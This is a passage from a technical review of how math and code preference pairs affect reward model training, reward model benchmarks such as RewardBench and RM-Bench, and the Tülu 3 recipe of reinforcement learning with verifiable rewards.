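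| 1.7B | 69.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 92.9 → 93.1 | 92.8 → 91.7 | 82.3 → 83.2 | 54.5 → 61.5 |
| 4B | 78.2 → 80.4 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 95.7 → 95.8 | 92.1 → 92.9 | 85.0 → 86.5 | 64.4 → 69.2 |
| 8B | 80.6 → 83.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 96.5 → 96.4 | 91.8 → 92.5 | 85.5 → 87.9 | 67.0 → 71.8 |

At every size, math scores improved more than code scores, and chat scores improved too, while safety scores hardly changed. This result, from a model that was already good, is the best evidence that code pairs can improve a general reward model outside code.

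The cause of the gain is still uncertain. Zhu and colleagues don't report a control that received the same amount of extra training on other carefully labeled pairs, so some of the gain might come from additional training in general. The mismatched programs could also have taught the model to detect answers that don't address the question, which is useful in chat. And the average gains of 2.2 to 2.7 points aren't much larger than the 1.2-point difference between two measurements of the same model. Liu and colleagues report an RM-Bench average of 82.6 for their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Zhu and colleagues measured 81.4.

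The pairs also come from good tests, which may be necessary for the effect. When Zhu and colleagues made pairs from problems with machine-written tests instead, the resulting reward model was less useful for training a policy. On CodeForces problems, for example, the policy solved 11.6% instead of 16.0%. They also got slightly worse results when they counted programs as correct for passing more than 70% of the tests rather than all of them.

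Training on code doesn't always help with math. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained a small language model to read several candidate solutions and pick the best. Training on math also improved its choices in code, but training on code brought only small and unstable improvements in math. The paper attributes the weaker results for code partly to unreliable unit tests. Zhu and colleagues had cleaner tests and started from a finished reward model, and either difference could explain why they found the opposite pattern.

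### When correctness improves and preference does not

Across these experiments, correctness and human preference don't always improve together. *WorldPM* (2025) found that larger preference models and more training data brought steady improvements in objective domains, where one answer is verifiably better, but not in subjective domains.

Reward models trained only on math or code may score low on PPE Preference partly because they give less weight to style, and not only because they haven't learned what people want. *WorldPM* found that its models relied less on style as training went on. If the people who labeled a benchmark preferred longer or better-formatted answers, a model that no longer favors such answers will lose points even when it judges the content well. The single-dataset scores can't separate this effect from a failure to learn what people want.

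The same split appears in J1, a family of generative reward models that Whitehouse and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning in 2025. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the 70-billion-parameter version scores 13.7 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter one on PPE Correctness (72.9 against 59.2) but only 6 points higher on PPE Preference (66.3 against 60.3).

Accuracy on subjective preferences can still improve. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, moving from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to an 8-billion-parameter one raised the PPE Preference score from 66.6 to 77.3. Liu and colleagues had carefully curated the training labels, using human-checked examples to guide language models in relabeling or discarding doubtful pairs. When they added 12 million pairs without this curation, performance barely improved. Bad labels may therefore be part of the difficulty with subjective preferences.

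The starting model can matter as much as the pairs. Chen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 on the same kind of mixture, with the same step-level math and code pairs. One started from an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model and first imitated about 8,700 written judgments by stronger models. The other started from a model that had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The first scored 67.0% on RM-Bench math and the second scored 83.9%. But on RMB, which covers everyday requests, the first scored 66.4% and the second 55.1%.

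RM-R1 solves a math or code problem itself before comparing the two answers, whereas for chat it writes a list of criteria. A starting model that is better at math therefore has an advantage in judging math. The 17-point difference in math, with the same comparison pairs, suggests that much of the apparent skill at judging math comes from the ability to do math. The pairs may mostly teach the model to use that ability when it judges.

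### Content, style and capacity

There are two opposing views of how correctness pairs affect the rest of a reward model. The optimistic view is that they train the model to rely less on style. In good correctness pairs, the long, tidy answer is sometimes wrong, so the model can't pick the right one from length and formatting alone. On this view, the model also relies less on style when scoring chat answers, because it uses the same weights.

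Zhu and colleagues' results fit this view. At 8 billion parameters, extra training on code raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the Hard split, 2.4 on Normal and 0.7 on Easy. The smallest model gained 7 points on Hard and lost 1.1 on Easy, as one would expect if it relied less on style. By contrast, the reweighting experiment by Wang, Donoway and Murfet raised accuracy on Hard but lowered it almost as much on Easy.

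Even so, a good deal of style bias remained. Among the programs that Zhu and colleagues' reward model ranked first in their groups, those that failed the tests were 28% longer and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords than those that passed. Among the programs ranked last, the correct ones were only half as long as the incorrect ones. The model's scores now depended partly on content, but length still influenced them, even in the domain it had trained on most recently.

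Math and code pairs could keep a general reward model from learning other things in two ways. They might contain cues so easy that the model learns nothing else from them, or they might use up capacity that the model needs for subjective judgments. Easy cues are a real problem in particular datasets, most clearly Magpie Ultra, and a bad chat dataset could have the same defect.

The idea of limited capacity has less support. If the network were running out of room, learning more about code should hurt the smallest model most. Instead, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had the largest chat gain of the three, 4.8 points. But this experiment added code pairs to a finished model without removing any other pairs. For a developer limited to 80,000 pairs, each math pair takes the place of a chat pair, and none of these experiments measures what happens to chat when the total is fixed.

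A simpler explanation is that correctness pairs tend to have better labels. Liu and colleagues measured how often different annotators matched verified human labels. Language models alone matched 75% of labels for objective pairs and 63% for subjective ones. With human guidance and similar examples to consult, they matched 93% and 84%. Math and code pairs are mostly objective, so a mixture with more of them may just contain fewer labeling mistakes.

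Liu and colleagues also noticed in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious patterns such as text format. They describe the finding as under-studied and give no figures. If it holds, mixing math pairs that favor short answers with chat pairs that favor long ones could cause this problem even when every label is correct.

The data favor the optimistic view when the pairs are well made and are added to broad training. But most of the support comes from results on one benchmark, in one experiment that didn't control for the extra training.

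### What developers still train on

Developers still use these pairs. *S2J* (2025) trained a generative reward model on math and knowledge questions with verifiable answers, together with human preferences from HelpSteer3. Two more generative reward models, both from 2026, start from the same mixture of about 109,000 pairs, which combines the Skywork collection, HelpSteer3, the step-level math pairs and Code-Preference-Pairs. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list the relevant differences between two answers before choosing. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model called STEP-GRM and checks each criterion the model applies.

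Both projects filter the mixture heavily. They first drop pairs where a large Qwen model disagrees with the label. After an initial round of training, they have the new reward model judge each remaining pair eight times and keep only the pairs it gets right between two and six times. This step probably removes pairs with an obvious giveaway, such as a stray turn marker, because the model would get them right every time. Each project uses only 5,000 pairs for reinforcement learning.

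Their results show that a reward model can judge math much better than chat, though they don't isolate the effect of the math and code pairs. Built on Qwen3-8B, RIGHTDIFF scores 75.9% on RM-Bench math and 73.1% on chat, and STEP-GRM scores 73.4% and 71.2%. JudgeLRM, an earlier generative reward model with the same base, scores 86.4% on math but only 54.2% on chat. Its training differs from that of the other two in many ways, so this gap isn't evidence that training on math pairs makes a model worse at judging chat.

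The continued use of these mixtures isn't strong evidence that they are the best available either. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3-8B averages 93.7% on RewardBench, compared with 86.1% for RIGHTDIFF, and also scores higher on RM-Bench, but it learned from far more data. Liu and colleagues classify 32.7% of the prompts in its source pool as coding and 7.5% as math, so it too had plenty of both.

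### From the reward model to the policy

A better benchmark score matters only if it leads to a better policy or a better choice among answers. Zhu and colleagues tested this for code by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy on the same problems twice, once with the original Skywork reward model and once with a version also trained on extra code pairs. In both runs, they replaced broken code with an empty answer and rescaled the scores the same way.

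Average accuracy on four programming benchmarks was 32.0% with the original reward model and 38.6% with the code-trained one. The largest gain was on CodeForces, from 10.0% to 19.6%. Rewarding the policy directly with unit tests gave an average of 37.0%. So code pairs can make a large difference when a reward model has to score code. But these policies were trained and tested only on code, so the experiment can't show how the extra pairs would affect a chat policy.

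Other studies trained policies for chat but changed too much at once to isolate the effect of math and code pairs. Liu and colleagues started with a fine-tuned Llama policy that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model lowered the average to 31.6, whereas the new one raised it to 40.9. The older reward model was trained on the math-heavy collection of about 80,000 pairs, but the new model's training mixture differs from that collection in size, labeling and almost everything else.

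*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) studied transfer in the policy itself, varying whether the training prompts were math or chat and whether a checker or a reward model supplied the reward. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved math and code nearly as much as training on math with a checker. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, while training with a checker soon reached a limit with either kind of prompt.

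The reward models in that study came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and their training had included a great deal of math and code. The study didn't vary the reward models' training pairs, so we can't tell whether a reward model without that background would also help with math without ever scoring a math answer. The policies also started as base models, which may already have had much of the ability that training brought out.

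None of these studies trains two general reward models that differ only in their math and code pairs and then uses each to train policies on both chat and math. Claims about how the pairs affect a general-purpose policy therefore rest on benchmark scores and one experiment with code.

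## What reasoning scores on reward model benchmarks measure

Developers often justify training on math and code pairs by citing a reward model's reasoning score. The score is the share of test items on which the reward model ranks a right answer above one or more wrong ones. Like training pairs, test items can contain right answers that regularly differ from the wrong ones in author, length or layout. A reward model can then score well without judging the reasoning.

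### RewardBench's math and code pairs

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its reasoning category has 447 math pairs and 984 code pairs, for a total of 1,431. The math pairs use PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to competition problems with a label on each step. The chosen answer is a reference solution written by a person, and the rejected answer is a wrong solution by GPT-4. The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which has the same 164 programming problems in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The chosen answer is a working function, and the rejected answer is a buggy one.

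Code pairs outnumber math pairs 2.2 to 1, so the scoring gives each math pair 2.2 times the weight of a code pair to make math and code count equally. A reward model that gets 95% on math and 70% on code scores 82.5%, whereas a plain average over all pairs would give 77.8%. A model with the two results reversed would also score 82.5%, so you can't tell from the category score whether a model is better at math or code.

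In the code half, the two functions often differ by only one or two tokens, so length and layout are almost no help in telling which one is correct. But the format is close to that of Code-Preference-Pairs, so a reward model trained on that dataset has already seen similar pairs. The 984 pairs also provide less independent evidence than 984 separate problems would, because each problem appears six times.

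The math half has a more serious flaw, which Kim, Kang and colleagues set out to measure in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). The correct solutions were written by people, who tend to skip steps, and the incorrect ones by GPT-4, which doesn't. A reward model that has only learned to prefer shorter solutions could therefore get most of these pairs right. Kim and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong.

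### One right solution against nine wrong ones

Kim and colleagues built a harder test, RewardMATH, from MATH500, which contains 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. For each problem, they replaced the human solution with a version rewritten by GPT-4 and paired it with nine wrong solutions. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that the wrong solutions come from a pool of 14 models. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the right solution above all nine wrong ones, so random guessing would get 10% on average.

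*AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of math models and reward models, lists scores on both tests. The table shows some of these scores in percent, with a calculated column in the middle.

| Reward model | RewardBench math | Nine independent wins at that rate | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7 | 88.9 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 96.9 | 75.1 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 62.4 | 37.3 |
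| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 76.7 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 11.3 | 51.3 |

Some drop is inevitable, because it is harder to get nine comparisons right than one. The middle column is the RewardBench accuracy raised to the ninth power, which is the expected score if the nine comparisons were independent. But they all involve the same correct solution, so a model that gets some of them right is more likely to get the rest right. A model that is as accurate on the new solutions as on the old ones should therefore match or beat the middle column.

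ArmoRM should have scored at least 89% but scored only 20.5%. Most of its apparent skill at math must have come from the contrast between human and GPT-4 solutions, or from wrong solutions that were easy to spot. The Qwen math model, which had scored slightly lower than ArmoRM on RewardBench, scored almost exactly what would be expected from nine comparisons.

The process reward model in the last row, which scores individual steps, shows the opposite pattern. *AceMath* suggests that the model did badly on RewardBench because the human solutions lacked the reasoning steps it needed.

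ArmoRM's result also casts doubt on the Magpie math pairs in the Skywork collection, since ArmoRM chose the winners.

RewardMATH has stylistic cues too. The right solution is always in GPT-4's words and the wrong ones come from many models, so a reward model's bias for or against GPT-4's style affects its score. Kim and colleagues also found that most language models used as judges scored close to zero, largely because they gave all ten solutions the same rating.

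*AceMath* includes a test that is closer to how people use reward models. Eight language models each wrote eight solutions per problem, and the reward model picked the best of eight drawn at random from those 64. On MATH500, an updated version of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model picked a correct solution 74.2% of the time. A majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, was correct 83.1% of the time, and the Qwen math model reached 86.6%. A reward model can therefore score about 97% on RewardBench's math pairs, be trained on a mixture full of math, and still choose solutions less accurately than a majority vote.

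### Answers from the same model

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided the authorship problem by having GPT-4o write both answers. For math and code, they sampled several answers to each prompt and used reference answers and unit tests to find one right and one wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each in plainer and shorter styles. The resulting set has 529 math and 228 code items. Right and wrong answers are close in length, with the most elaborate math solutions averaging 720 tokens in both groups.

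The best reward model of 2024, again the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code, where guessing gives 50%. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, it scored 28.4% on math and 30.7% on code. The largest code-trained reward model from Zhu and colleagues has since scored above 75% in both domains.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took the same idea further in PPE. For its correctness part, they sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a single model and ran a checker on them. They dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. The wrong answers are therefore a model's own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, rather than planted errors. The math problems come from MATH and the code problems from MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python tasks.

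Even when the same model writes both answers, length can indicate which one is correct. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that favors longer answers. It picked the correct answer 50% of the time in math but 31% in code, so always picking the shorter program would score about 69%. Only one of the 15 reward models and judges in their results beat that score on code.

Some models also scored much higher on math than on code, a gap that a single "reasoning" score would hide. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 73% on math and 44% on code, and Claude 3.5, used as a judge, scored 86% and 54%.

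Small changes to the input can skew reward model scores, as style and authorship can. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues paraphrased or otherwise slightly changed the inputs of existing benchmarks in *reWordBench*, the accuracy of some leading reward models fell well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, including to other kinds of change.

### The math domain of RewardBench 2

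RM-Bench and PPE reuse public problems, which the reward model or its starting model may have seen in training. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from unreleased prompts that people had typed into chatbots. Its math domain has 183 prompts, including some on middle school physics and college chemistry. Each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

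Malik and colleagues sampled answers from eight models and used the most common result as the provisional reference. A small language model then graded the answers against it. Rounding, units and long answers caused grading errors, so the researchers checked every item by hand. The four answers to a prompt can come from different models, so a reward model's scores could partly reflect which model wrote each answer. In a separate test, they found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were initialized from.

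RewardBench 2 has no separate code domain, so its average score can't directly support a claim that code pairs made a reward model better at code.

In the results published in 2025, the Llama-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model had the highest math score of any trained reward model, at 77.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, scored 89.8%. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which now lists results for 188 systems, still doesn't consider the benchmark saturated.

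With only 183 items, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so small differences between scores are weak evidence. The starting model also strongly affects scores, as it did for RM-R1. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs, the one built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on math, 71.6% to 69.9%.

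### Whether higher scores lead to better policies

RewardBench does poorly at identifying which reward models train better policies. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with the results of policies trained with them by PPO on math, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.21 for RewardBench and 0.55 for RM-Bench. They describe the RM-Bench correlation as strong, but it comes from only four reward models and has a p-value of 0.07. They also used the Hard score for math and the Normal score for code, which could have affected the result.

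Kim and colleagues found a strong correlation between RewardMATH scores and the results of policies optimized for math, and almost none for RewardBench scores. One small reward model ranked near the top of RewardBench, but in best-of-N sampling its picks soon became less accurate as N grew.

Frick and colleagues ran the broadest test, which LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes in more detail. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. A Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each ranked them. The team then used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's choices and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies.

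Accuracy on math predicted the votes better than accuracy on any of the other four subjects in PPE's correctness part. The published correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's rating is about 0.75 for math and 0.41 for code. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes better than any of the correctness measures.

This is the best evidence here that reward models which judge math better also tend to be more useful for chat. But it doesn't show that adding math pairs would make a reward model more useful, because the nine reward models differ in size, starting model and training data, and a better starting model could improve both math and chat judgments.

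### Adding Skywork pairs to Tülu pairs

Malik and colleagues came closer to a controlled test, because they trained the reward models themselves and varied the training data. They always used Tülu 3 8B SFT as the policy, which has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They ran PPO on it with 17 reward models, using prompts from the Tülu preference data and a KL coefficient of 0.05. They also used reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same policy.

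The table shows eight of the 17. "After PPO" is an average over nine tasks, where the policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The best-of-16 average uses a different set of tasks, so the last two columns aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward model started from | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu (second run) | 59.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
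| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B RL | Tülu and Skywork | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, higher learning rate | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

The top three rows share a starting model, a learning rate and a single pass over the data. Adding the Skywork pairs raised the RewardBench 2 score by about 8 points. After PPO, the policy scored 60.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the two Tülu runs without those pairs. Its gain over their average was 0.5 points, smaller than the 0.8-point difference between them. The reward model that scored 68.7 had a different starting point, and its policy did no better. The best policy, at 60.7, was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6.

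PPO does need a reasonable reward model. Three of the bad ones that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed labels scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. But among reward models that shared the policy's lineage and prompt distribution, those scoring between about 50 and 69 produced policies with no visible difference in performance. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which may hide some of the harm that a weaker reward model does later in training.

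A high score was more informative about best-of-16 results. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results, and scores in the math domain predicted results on math and coding tasks especially well. But the sample includes very poor reward models, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In the matched runs, 8 more points on the benchmark came with a gain of less than one point in best-of-16.

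Magpie math and code pairs make up less than half of the Skywork collection, and adding the collection also increased the number of training pairs by about 30%, so the results don't show that math and code pairs are useless for PPO.

The benchmark gains weren't in math either. For reward models that started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the best runs went from 81.1 to 89.8 on safety and from 71.3 to 88.9 on Focus, a domain that tests whether an answer addresses the question. Math fell from 62.3 to 57.9. Malik and colleagues made the same comparison for five other starting models, and the change in math ranged from −2.2 to +7.1. The average change over all six was +0.4. The added math and code pairs mostly didn't raise math scores, so we can't learn from these runs what a policy would gain from a reward model that had become better at math.

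### The reward model and the policy should share a lineage

The last two rows of the table show a much larger effect. With the same Tülu pairs and training settings, a reward model that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2, at least 9 points more than those that started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, but its policy ended at 56.4 instead of about 60. With both sets of pairs, the Llama-based reward model scored 72.9 and its policy ended at 54.5, barely above the policy's starting score.

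Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage here is narrower than model family. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but different teams trained them in different ways. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient to 0.0325. The Llama-based models also score well on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, so the gap isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

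The training prompts also matter. The reward model trained only on Skywork pairs scored 65.6 on the benchmark, higher than the Tülu-only models, but the policy trained with it scored slightly lower than theirs, at 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the Skywork pairs and the PPO prompts, which came from the Tülu data.

The Llama-based models did better than the others in best-of-16, so they could rank the policy's answers reasonably well. The trouble appeared only when the policy trained against them. Malik and colleagues don't establish why, but they advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model rather than downloading the finished reward model.

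Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps. Suppose two reward models rank every pair correctly, one with gaps of 2 and the other with gaps of 0.01. Both score 100% on the benchmark, but they give very different rewards to a policy trained with PPO. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and others, which found that the variance of a reward model's scores on the policy's answers affects how well training works, separately from accuracy.

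### Checkable problems are the ones a checker can score

People who build math and code benchmarks for reward models have to know which answers are right, so most items come with a reference answer or unit tests. An automatic checker can use these to grade answers. A reasoning score therefore mainly measures how well a reward model does on problems where developers could use a checker instead.

Suppose a training run includes math problems and chat prompts. A checker rewards math answers by comparing them with reference answers, and the reward model scores only chat answers. If the reward model were replaced with one that guesses on math but scores every chat answer the same as before, every reward would stay the same, so the policy would learn the same things. Raising the reward model's math accuracy from 60% to 80% therefore wouldn't affect what the policy learns, unless the extra training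 also changed how it scores chat or the developers initialized the value model with its weights.

Malik and colleagues used the reward model to score answers to every prompt in their PPO runs, rather than splitting the prompts this way, and even then a higher benchmark score brought no clear gain. A high reasoning score is a good reason to include math and code pairs if the reward model will judge such answers itself, for example in best-of-N on questions without a reference answer. Otherwise, whether to include them depends on whether learning to judge math improves the model's judgment of chat.

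## Tulu 3: reinforcement learning with checkers in place of a reward model

Tülu 3 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), first released in November 2024 with its training data and code. Lambert and colleagues, who developed it, used both comparison pairs and checkers. They also tried adding extra math and code pairs, and adding a reward model's score to a checker's reward, but dropped both. Lambert writes in the later textbook that people now see the checker stage as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) counts Tülu 3 among the open recipes that established RLVR, and describes RLVR as a change in which "the reward model disappears". Tülu 3 still used a reward model, though in a less visible role.

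Training starts from Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. The three stages are supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 prompts with written answers, preference training, and RLVR.

### Pairs rated by GPT-4o

For the preference stage, the team sampled answers to each prompt from four models in a larger pool. For some prompts, they ensured that one answer came from their own fine-tuned model. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one.

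This procedure never compares a math answer with a reference or runs a program. Suppose a clear solution with an arithmetic slip gets ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 2, for an average of 4.25, and a correct but terse one gets 3, 4, 4 and 5, for an average of 4. The wrong solution becomes the chosen one. Lambert and colleagues tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, and the resulting policies differed little on GSM8K, scoring between 74.8 and 75.5.

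They trained the policy on these pairs with a version of DPO that divides by the length of each answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the reward model loss, but the score is the average change per token in the policy's log-probability, multiplied by $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and, since the start of training, the log-probability has risen by 10 for a 100-token chosen answer and fallen by 10 for a 200-token rejected answer. Their scores are 0.5 and −0.25, so the preference probability is about 0.68.

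The team also trained a reward model on one version of the pairs and used it for PPO. The resulting policies scored slightly lower on average than the DPO policy, and PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. But the team trained this reward model only once and didn't tune it, so the result is a better guide to how much compute PPO needs than to how well its policies can perform.

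### The persona math and code pairs

To get more prompts for particular skills, Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a problem suited to each. These persona prompts include about 220,000 math problems and 35,000 Python problems. In a third set, the answers must meet precise constraints, such as having exactly three paragraphs.

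Tulu 3 made preference pairs from instruction, math and code prompts and tested adding them to a base mixture. Only the instruction pairs improved both the average score and the score on their own target, IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. The math and code pairs didn't improve scores in their own subjects and slightly lowered the average, so Tulu 3 left them out.

This is evidence against those particular math and code pairs, but weaker evidence against correctness pairs in general. The math and code pairs apparently came from the usual GPT-4o ratings, so the chosen answer could be wrong or both answers could be right. The instruction pairs, which did work, are close to correctness pairs. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and an answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected answer to the original. If the original asked for three paragraphs, for example, the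 rejected answer might have four.

The team also used GPT-4o's ratings to build more than 66,000 instruction pairs, and kept the roughly 26,000 whose chosen answer passed a checker. But adding these checked pairs raised IFEval by only one point and slightly lowered the average. The filter tested only the chosen answers, so some of the rejected ones may have satisfied the constraints too.

The policy had also already seen all of the persona math and code prompts in supervised fine-tuning, with answers by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate test, prompts left out of fine-tuning worked slightly better in DPO than reused ones. Removing the math data from fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's GSM8K score from 76.2 to 64.1 and its MATH score from 31.5 to 23.5. The model may have already learned most of what it could from the persona problems before DPO began.

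In the experiment, the team also trained a policy directly on the pairs. They didn't train one reward model with the persona pairs and another without them, so we don't know whether the pairs would have improved the reward model's scores.

### The math and code pairs that stayed

Tülu 3's preference data still contains math and code. Lambert and colleagues list 26,356 DPO prompts from OpenMathInstruct 2, 8,677 from NuminaMath-TIR and 14,200 from the coding dataset Evol CodeAlpaca. Together they account for 49,233 of about 425,000 prompts.

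Not every listed prompt went into every model's mixture, and the team doesn't break down the final mixtures by subject. Prompts reused from fine-tuning supplied 116,355 of the 8B model's 271,409 pairs. If math and code made up the same share of those pairs as of the datasets the prompts came from, they would account for about 29,000 pairs, or 11% of the mixture. UltraFeedback and the real user chats in WildChat probably add more.

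So the team rejected two extra sets of math and code pairs but kept many others, and they report no run without the ones they kept. Malik and colleagues compared reward models trained on Tülu pairs with and without the Skywork collection. The kept pairs also affect how to interpret that comparison, because even the Tülu-only models had probably been trained on thousands of math and code pairs.

### Checkers for math and instructions, but not code

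The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints. These counts are from the original paper's table; Lambert's textbook gives a total of about 10,000. The MATH checker tries three ways of finding the final answer in a response, and each type of constraint has its own checking function. A response received 10 points for passing and lost 10 points if it didn't finish.

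Tülu 3 had no code checker. Lambert and colleagues left more complex checkers to future work, although they cite earlier projects that used the results of running code as a reward. We therefore can't tell from Tülu 3 whether unit tests make code pairs unnecessary.

The team first trained on GSM8K, MATH and the instructions separately. In each case the policy improved on the matching benchmark, but its average over all benchmarks didn't always rise. They then used GSM8K alone to test two ways of using a reward model in training.

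### Adding the reward model's score

In the first test, Lambert and colleagues trained the policy on the checker's reward plus a reward model's score. They ran both this setup and the checker alone with six KL coefficients from 0.1 to 0.001. Trying several coefficients matters because adding a reward changes how far the policy moves from its starting point, so a comparison at one coefficient could favor either method by chance.

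The checker alone gave better GSM8K results than the checker combined with the reward model's score. Adding that score also made the results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. The average usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, but in this comparison the run that moved furthest had the highest average. Tulu 3 shows these results in plots, without a table of scores, so it's hard to say how large the difference was.

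The extra score from the reward model could hurt training. Suppose the reward model gives a terse correct solution 1 and a long correct solution 3. The checker adds 10 for a correct answer, so the totals are 11 and 13, and training favors the longer solution although both are right. A wrong solution with a score of 3 still gets only 3 in total, so correct solutions usually earn more than wrong ones. But on a problem that the policy always solves, all the variation in reward comes from the reward model, and its scores add noise if they have little to do with good math.

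The reward model in these experiments was trained on UltraFeedback's general preference pairs. The team describes no attempt to find a better one or to train one on correctness pairs. They also combined the two rewards only by adding them, though there are other ways. The result is a good reason not to add an ordinary reward model's score to a reliable checker's on easy math problems, but it doesn't show whether a reward model that was better at math would have helped.

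### A reward model with extra math pairs

One of the failed experiments that Tülu 3 reports comes closer to addressing that question. Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model on the Skywork collection, then on math pairs made with their own pipeline. They used it for online DPO, in which the policy writes two answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the better one, and the policy trains on the resulting pair.

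The Tulu 3 team ran this on math problems for 200,000 episodes, starting from one of their DPO models. GSM8K improved little or not at all, and MATH got worse. They tried several sampling temperatures and KL coefficients but didn't pursue the method further.

This is some evidence against using a learned score where a checker is available, because the reward model had extra math training and was scoring math answers. However, the labels again came from GPT-4o's ratings, and the Skywork collection included the Magpie Ultra pairs with the stray turn marker. The team also gives no results for the same reward model without the extra math pairs, so the pairs could have helped it without making it good enough to train a policy.

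### Starting the value model from a reward model

The second test on GSM8K instead used the reward model's weights to initialize PPO's value model. The value model's predictions are especially important with a checker, because the checker scores each response only once, at the end.

PPO estimates how much better or worse each token made the outcome from changes in these predictions. With the settings in Tülu 3, and leaving out the KL penalty, the advantage of token $t$ is

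$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \lambda = 0.95$$

where $V_t$ is the predicted reward before the token and $r_t$ is the reward received after it. The prediction after the last token counts as zero. Suppose the value model predicts 6 points at the start of a solution. The policy sets up the right equation and the prediction rises to 8, then it makes an arithmetic error and the prediction falls to 3. When the checker finally gives 0, the three changes are +2, −5 and −3. The value model has located the mistake, even though the checker only reported that the answer was wrong.

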